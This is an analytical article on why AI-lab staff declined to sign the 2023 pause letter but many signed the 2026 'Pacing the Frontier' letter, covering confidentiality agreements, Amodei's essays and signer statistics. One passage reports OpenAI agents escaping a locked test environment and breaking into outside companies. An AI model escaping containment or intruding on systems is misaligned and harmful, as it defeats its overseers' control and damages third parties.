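The chief executive's remarks came too late to influence the OpenAI researchers who decided in the first few days whether to sign. Unless managers told them privately, they had to guess what he thought. Anyone who signed in the mistaken belief that he agreed would have publicly asked the company to do something he thought misguided, which is uncomfortable even at a company with no rule against it.

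Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, did not sign either, but he had already talked about pausing. When the mathematician Hannah Fry asked him in an interview whether DeepMind had a responsibility to "hit pause" at any point, he answered, "Potentially." He imagined doing so as AI approached a grey area where it might become dangerous, so that researchers could stop improving performance and study their systems in detail. FLI evidently saw him as a partial ally. To show that the top laboratories acknowledged the risks, the letter's footnotes cite a TIME interview in which Hassabis urged caution and an ABC interview in which Altman admitted to being a little scared.

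Both men accepted that a slowdown might be right later. The real disagreement between the letter and the people running the laboratories was therefore about timing, as FLI had replied to OpenAI, "That point is now". The laboratory leaders' view may have been sincere, since GPT-4 was not obviously near any dangerous threshold. But promising to slow down at some unspecified time committed their companies to nothing.

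### Hinton before and after Google

Geoffrey Hinton is the best example of the difference between what an employee thinks and what he feels able to say. He left Google in the spring of 2023 and told the New York Times that he had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had quit. He said on Twitter that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected Google, and that Google had acted very responsibly.

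Hinton's account is direct testimony that a job kept a leading researcher quiet. His motive sounds much more like loyalty than fear. He was 75, famous and about to retire, so Google had little to threaten him with, and he did not claim that anyone had told him to keep silent.

Geoffrey Hinton's job does not explain why he didn't sign, because FLI was still collecting signatures when he left and was free to speak. He told CNN in early May that he had not signed because China would not stop if the United States did, and he told Reuters that a pause was completely unrealistic. He signed the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement that month, but not the pause letter.

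As far as anyone can tell, Hinton's job at Google was not why he didn't sign the letter, though it would have been a plausible explanation in March. The same may be true of many others, but most of them have never been in a position to show it, because they stayed in the industry or left without explaining why they had not signed.

### What employees said in 2024

The best testimony about pressure from employers is the June 2024 open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The Hill reported that 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, six of them anonymously. They wrote that "broad confidentiality agreements" prevented them from voicing their concerns except to the companies that might be failing to address those concerns.

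The signers asked the companies not to retaliate against staff who raise safety concerns and not to use agreements that stop people from criticising them, according to Engadget. They also wanted an anonymous way to warn regulators and the public. People who felt entirely safe would have had little reason to ask for these protections, and nearly half of the signers signed anonymously.

The letter is about warnings in general, not the events of March 2023. A confidentiality agreement would not normally stop someone from signing the pause letter, since a signature reveals no company secrets, but it might have stopped them from explaining why they signed. For example, an OpenAI researcher who had seen something alarming in an unreleased model could have signed without being free to tell anyone what it was.

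OpenAI's agreements with departing staff were a bigger obstacle. Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had asked people who left to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI ended the practice after the report. Those shares were worth a great deal to many employees, so their fear of speaking out was hard to separate from their financial interest.

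The agreements also make later silence hard to interpret. If OpenAI had pressured its researchers not to sign in March 2023, we would normally expect some of them to say so after leaving. But anyone who left in the following year may have signed a promise that made it expensive to talk, so a lack of complaints from that period is weak evidence of how OpenAI treated its staff.

Ramana Kumar signed the pause letter while at DeepMind. He had left by the time of the 2024 letter, which he and six others signed by name. Fear didn't stop him from signing in 2023, but that doesn't show he thought colleagues could safely speak out, and a year later he publicly supported giving them more protection.

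### The argument for working at the frontier

Some laboratory researchers may have refused to sign because they thought that pausing in 2023 was a mistake. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), explained this view in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that the idea of a pause "made little sense back then". He asked what anyone would have done with the extra time. He argued that the models of 2023 could not act coherently on their own or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying them to learn about alignment was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology, but he called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

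Nora Belrose had made a similar argument in the September 2023 debate, that researchers need strong models to learn from. She did not have Amodei's stake in the outcome, which is some reason to think people could hold the view honestly.

But his answer overlooks much of what FLI wanted to do with the time. The letter called for safety protocols, outside audits and new regulators as well as technical research. Amodei's own plan for 2026 starts with outside evaluators working inside each company, followed by coordination among companies in democratic countries and then among governments. None of this required a model stronger than GPT-4. He also wrote that "passing laws can take time" (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*), which is a good reason to have started in 2023.

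Amodei sets out the broader case for working inside a leading company in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), dated November. He argues that because several companies can build powerful AI, the risk depends heavily on how they build it. He says a careful company can publish its safety methods and attract good staff, and its rivals will copy it to compete. He calls this a "Race to the Top". When a responsible practice leads recruits to choose Anthropic, he tells them to mention it to the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

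A researcher who believes that Anthropic improves the whole industry by being near the front has a reason, unrelated to pay or fear, not to sign a pause letter: stopping Anthropic's training might reduce its influence. Amodei admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field", which is the main difficulty with this strategy. He also says the strategy still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead.

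In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz used that admission against Amodei, arguing that a company has less need to race for first place if it can raise other companies' standards from second. Mowshowitz also thinks the standard Anthropic is pulling others towards is "woefully inadequate", so reaching it isn't worth speeding up the race. Amodei claims that Anthropic gives up money for its principles, but Mowshowitz found that it sometimes does the right thing at a cost and sometimes doesn't.

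Neither essay can prove what Anthropic's researchers believed in March 2023, because Amodei wrote both more than three years later and had an obvious interest in defending his company's record. But both are consistent with what Anthropic published before the pause letter, so its staff could at least have held the belief at the time. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", even though he now wants the industry to slow down.

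### A letter the laboratories could endorse

"Pacing the Frontier" came out on 28 July 2026 with 1,134 signers, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The copy by akrolsmir lists 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and a few from smaller companies. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. Anthropic said its research on AI systems that help build their successors pointed to the need for such tools.

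The two letters called for very different things, so comparing these numbers with the three known DeepMind signers of 2023 does not show that laboratory staff had changed their minds or lost their fear. Amodei's essay two months later called for something different again.

| | Pause letter, March 2023 | "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Amodei's essay, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addressed to | All AI laboratories, with governments as a fallback | The US government | AI companies and governments |
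| Main request | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development | Slow the improvement of AI capabilities |
| When | Immediately | No date for any slowdown | Now, starting with outside evaluators |
| How long | At least six months | Not stated | Not fixed; even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk |
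| Must training stop? | Yes, above GPT-4's level | No | No |

"Pacing the Frontier" says that society "may need the option to buy time", because AI companies believe they are close to automating AI research and progress might then outrun human control. It does not ask anyone to use that option yet, so an OpenAI employee could sign it without asking OpenAI to do anything. Signing it was therefore much less disloyal than signing the pause letter would have been in 2023.

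Amodei's essay goes further, since he wants capabilities to improve more slowly now. But he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training", only taking enough time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm that they are. He would still have rejected FLI's central request. In one way he is more ambitious than FLI, because the year or two he hopes to gain is longer than the minimum pause FLI proposed.

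Some of the 2026 signers said they would not have supported a halt. An OpenAI employee who posts as viemccoy, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, was "not in favor of stopping" but called the 2026 letter the first of its kind that seemed "meaningfully reasonable", because it asked the government for something that laboratories could not do alone. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. The content of the request explains well enough why people like these signed.

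Others wanted more than the letter requested and said so under their own names. Leo Gao of OpenAI described "a deadly race" and wrote that the companies must coordinate to slow down. Swante Scholz of Google worried that his company was making catastrophe more likely by contributing to the race. Luke Bennett, a manager at Anthropic, saw "nothing to lose from collectively slowing down". By 2026, at least some staff felt free to criticise the race that their employers were running, which was easier because Amodei had signed as well.

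Of the 1,134 people on the launch-day list, 267 were anonymous, or nearly a quarter. Some may value their privacy or want to avoid calls from journalists. But it is striking that so many hid their names on a mild request that senior figures at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had also signed. A much larger share might have wanted anonymity in 2023, when the pause letter's request was far harder on their employers and none of their bosses had signed first.

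The share of staff who signed also varied between companies. Mowshowitz reproduced a calculation by Andrew Trask, who divided each company's signers as of the evening of the launch by its employee count on LinkedIn. He got 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google and DeepMind. The Google figure is rough, partly because some signers worked elsewhere in Google, such as its cloud business, but the ranking may still reflect a real difference. Anthropic's chief executive and several of its co-founders signed, while Altman and Hassabis do not appear among the senior names at the top of the copy. Staff may have followed their leaders, or Anthropic may have hired more people who worry about AI.

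The attitude of senior people seems to matter at Meta too. TIME noted that no Meta employees had signed the extinction statement of May 2023, when the company's chief AI scientist was Yann LeCun, who dismissed such fears. In 2026 its new chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed "Pacing the Frontier" along with dozens of colleagues, commenting that AI was progressing at a rate society "might not be ready for". Meta's workforce had also changed in those three years, which may explain part of the difference.

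Employers may have influenced the 2026 letter more through its wording than through who signed it. Nate Soares, who signed in 2023, was glad the letter existed but thought it understated the danger. He objected to phrases such as "may need" and "to realize AI's potential", and would have written that society may need the option to stop before automated research gets out of control. He was sure that "everyone's communications teams fought hard" over the text, though he was guessing, since he did not help draft it. Mowshowitz also assumed there had been fights behind the scenes, and thought many of the signers would not have signed a letter that used the word "stop".

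### What changed besides the request

AI had changed a great deal between the two letters. On 21 July 2026, a week before "Pacing the Frontier" came out, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, including the AI company Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its training. He later said, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt.

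Nothing comparable had happened by March 2023. A researcher who declined to sign then but signed in 2026 could have been following the evidence throughout, without having changed employers or become braver. Matthew Rahtz of Google, who had spent three years testing what AI models could do, wrote that the recent pace of progress had been "a shock".

The companies' financial interests had also changed, but were no easier to interpret. Altman agreed with Amodei's essay within days, and the technology writer Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Elon Musk and Hassabis also expressed support. Alberto mentions a cynical reading of the essay as "a marketing ploy" before Anthropic sells shares to the public. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic had already filed draft papers for such a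 sale, and that Musk's xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its work.

A leading AI company may well benefit if everyone slows down together, and Amodei promised that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice "commercial advantage". But people also use financial interest to explain why the laboratories refused to pause in 2023. If the same motive can explain both support and refusal, people who cite it need to specify in advance which one it predicts. Otherwise, the explanation can't be proved wrong and provides no information about any particular researcher.

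### People who appear in both years

Krakovna and Kenton both signed the two letters while working for Google. Kenton said in 2026 that an option to buy time would be "extremely useful" for alignment research, particularly for finding better ways to oversee AI as it becomes more capable. His case is good evidence that the two requests are compatible and that a Google employee could openly support the stronger one.

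The 2023 PDF also lists Alyssa M Vance, a data scientist at Blue Rose Research, and the 2026 copy lists an Alyssa Vance at Anthropic. If they are the same person, as seems likely, a signatory of the pause letter was later willing to work at a frontier laboratory and was hired by one. That would be a small exception to the idea that signatories stay away from such laboratories.

Three researchers whose work FLI cited in the pause letter later signed "Pacing the Frontier" while working at AI laboratories: Joe Carlsmith at Anthropic, Tyna Eloundou at OpenAI and Laura Weidinger at Google. Being cited did not make them signers of the 2023 letter. Eloundou, who already worked at OpenAI in 2023, may have been unwilling to sign such letters as an employee then, may have disagreed with FLI's request, or may never have considered it.

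The two lists together show that laboratory employees could sign a letter about slowing AI, but not how many people at OpenAI or Anthropic wanted to sign in March 2023 and held back because of their jobs. A survey of the 2026 signers who already worked there at the time could give a much better estimate, particularly if it were anonymous.
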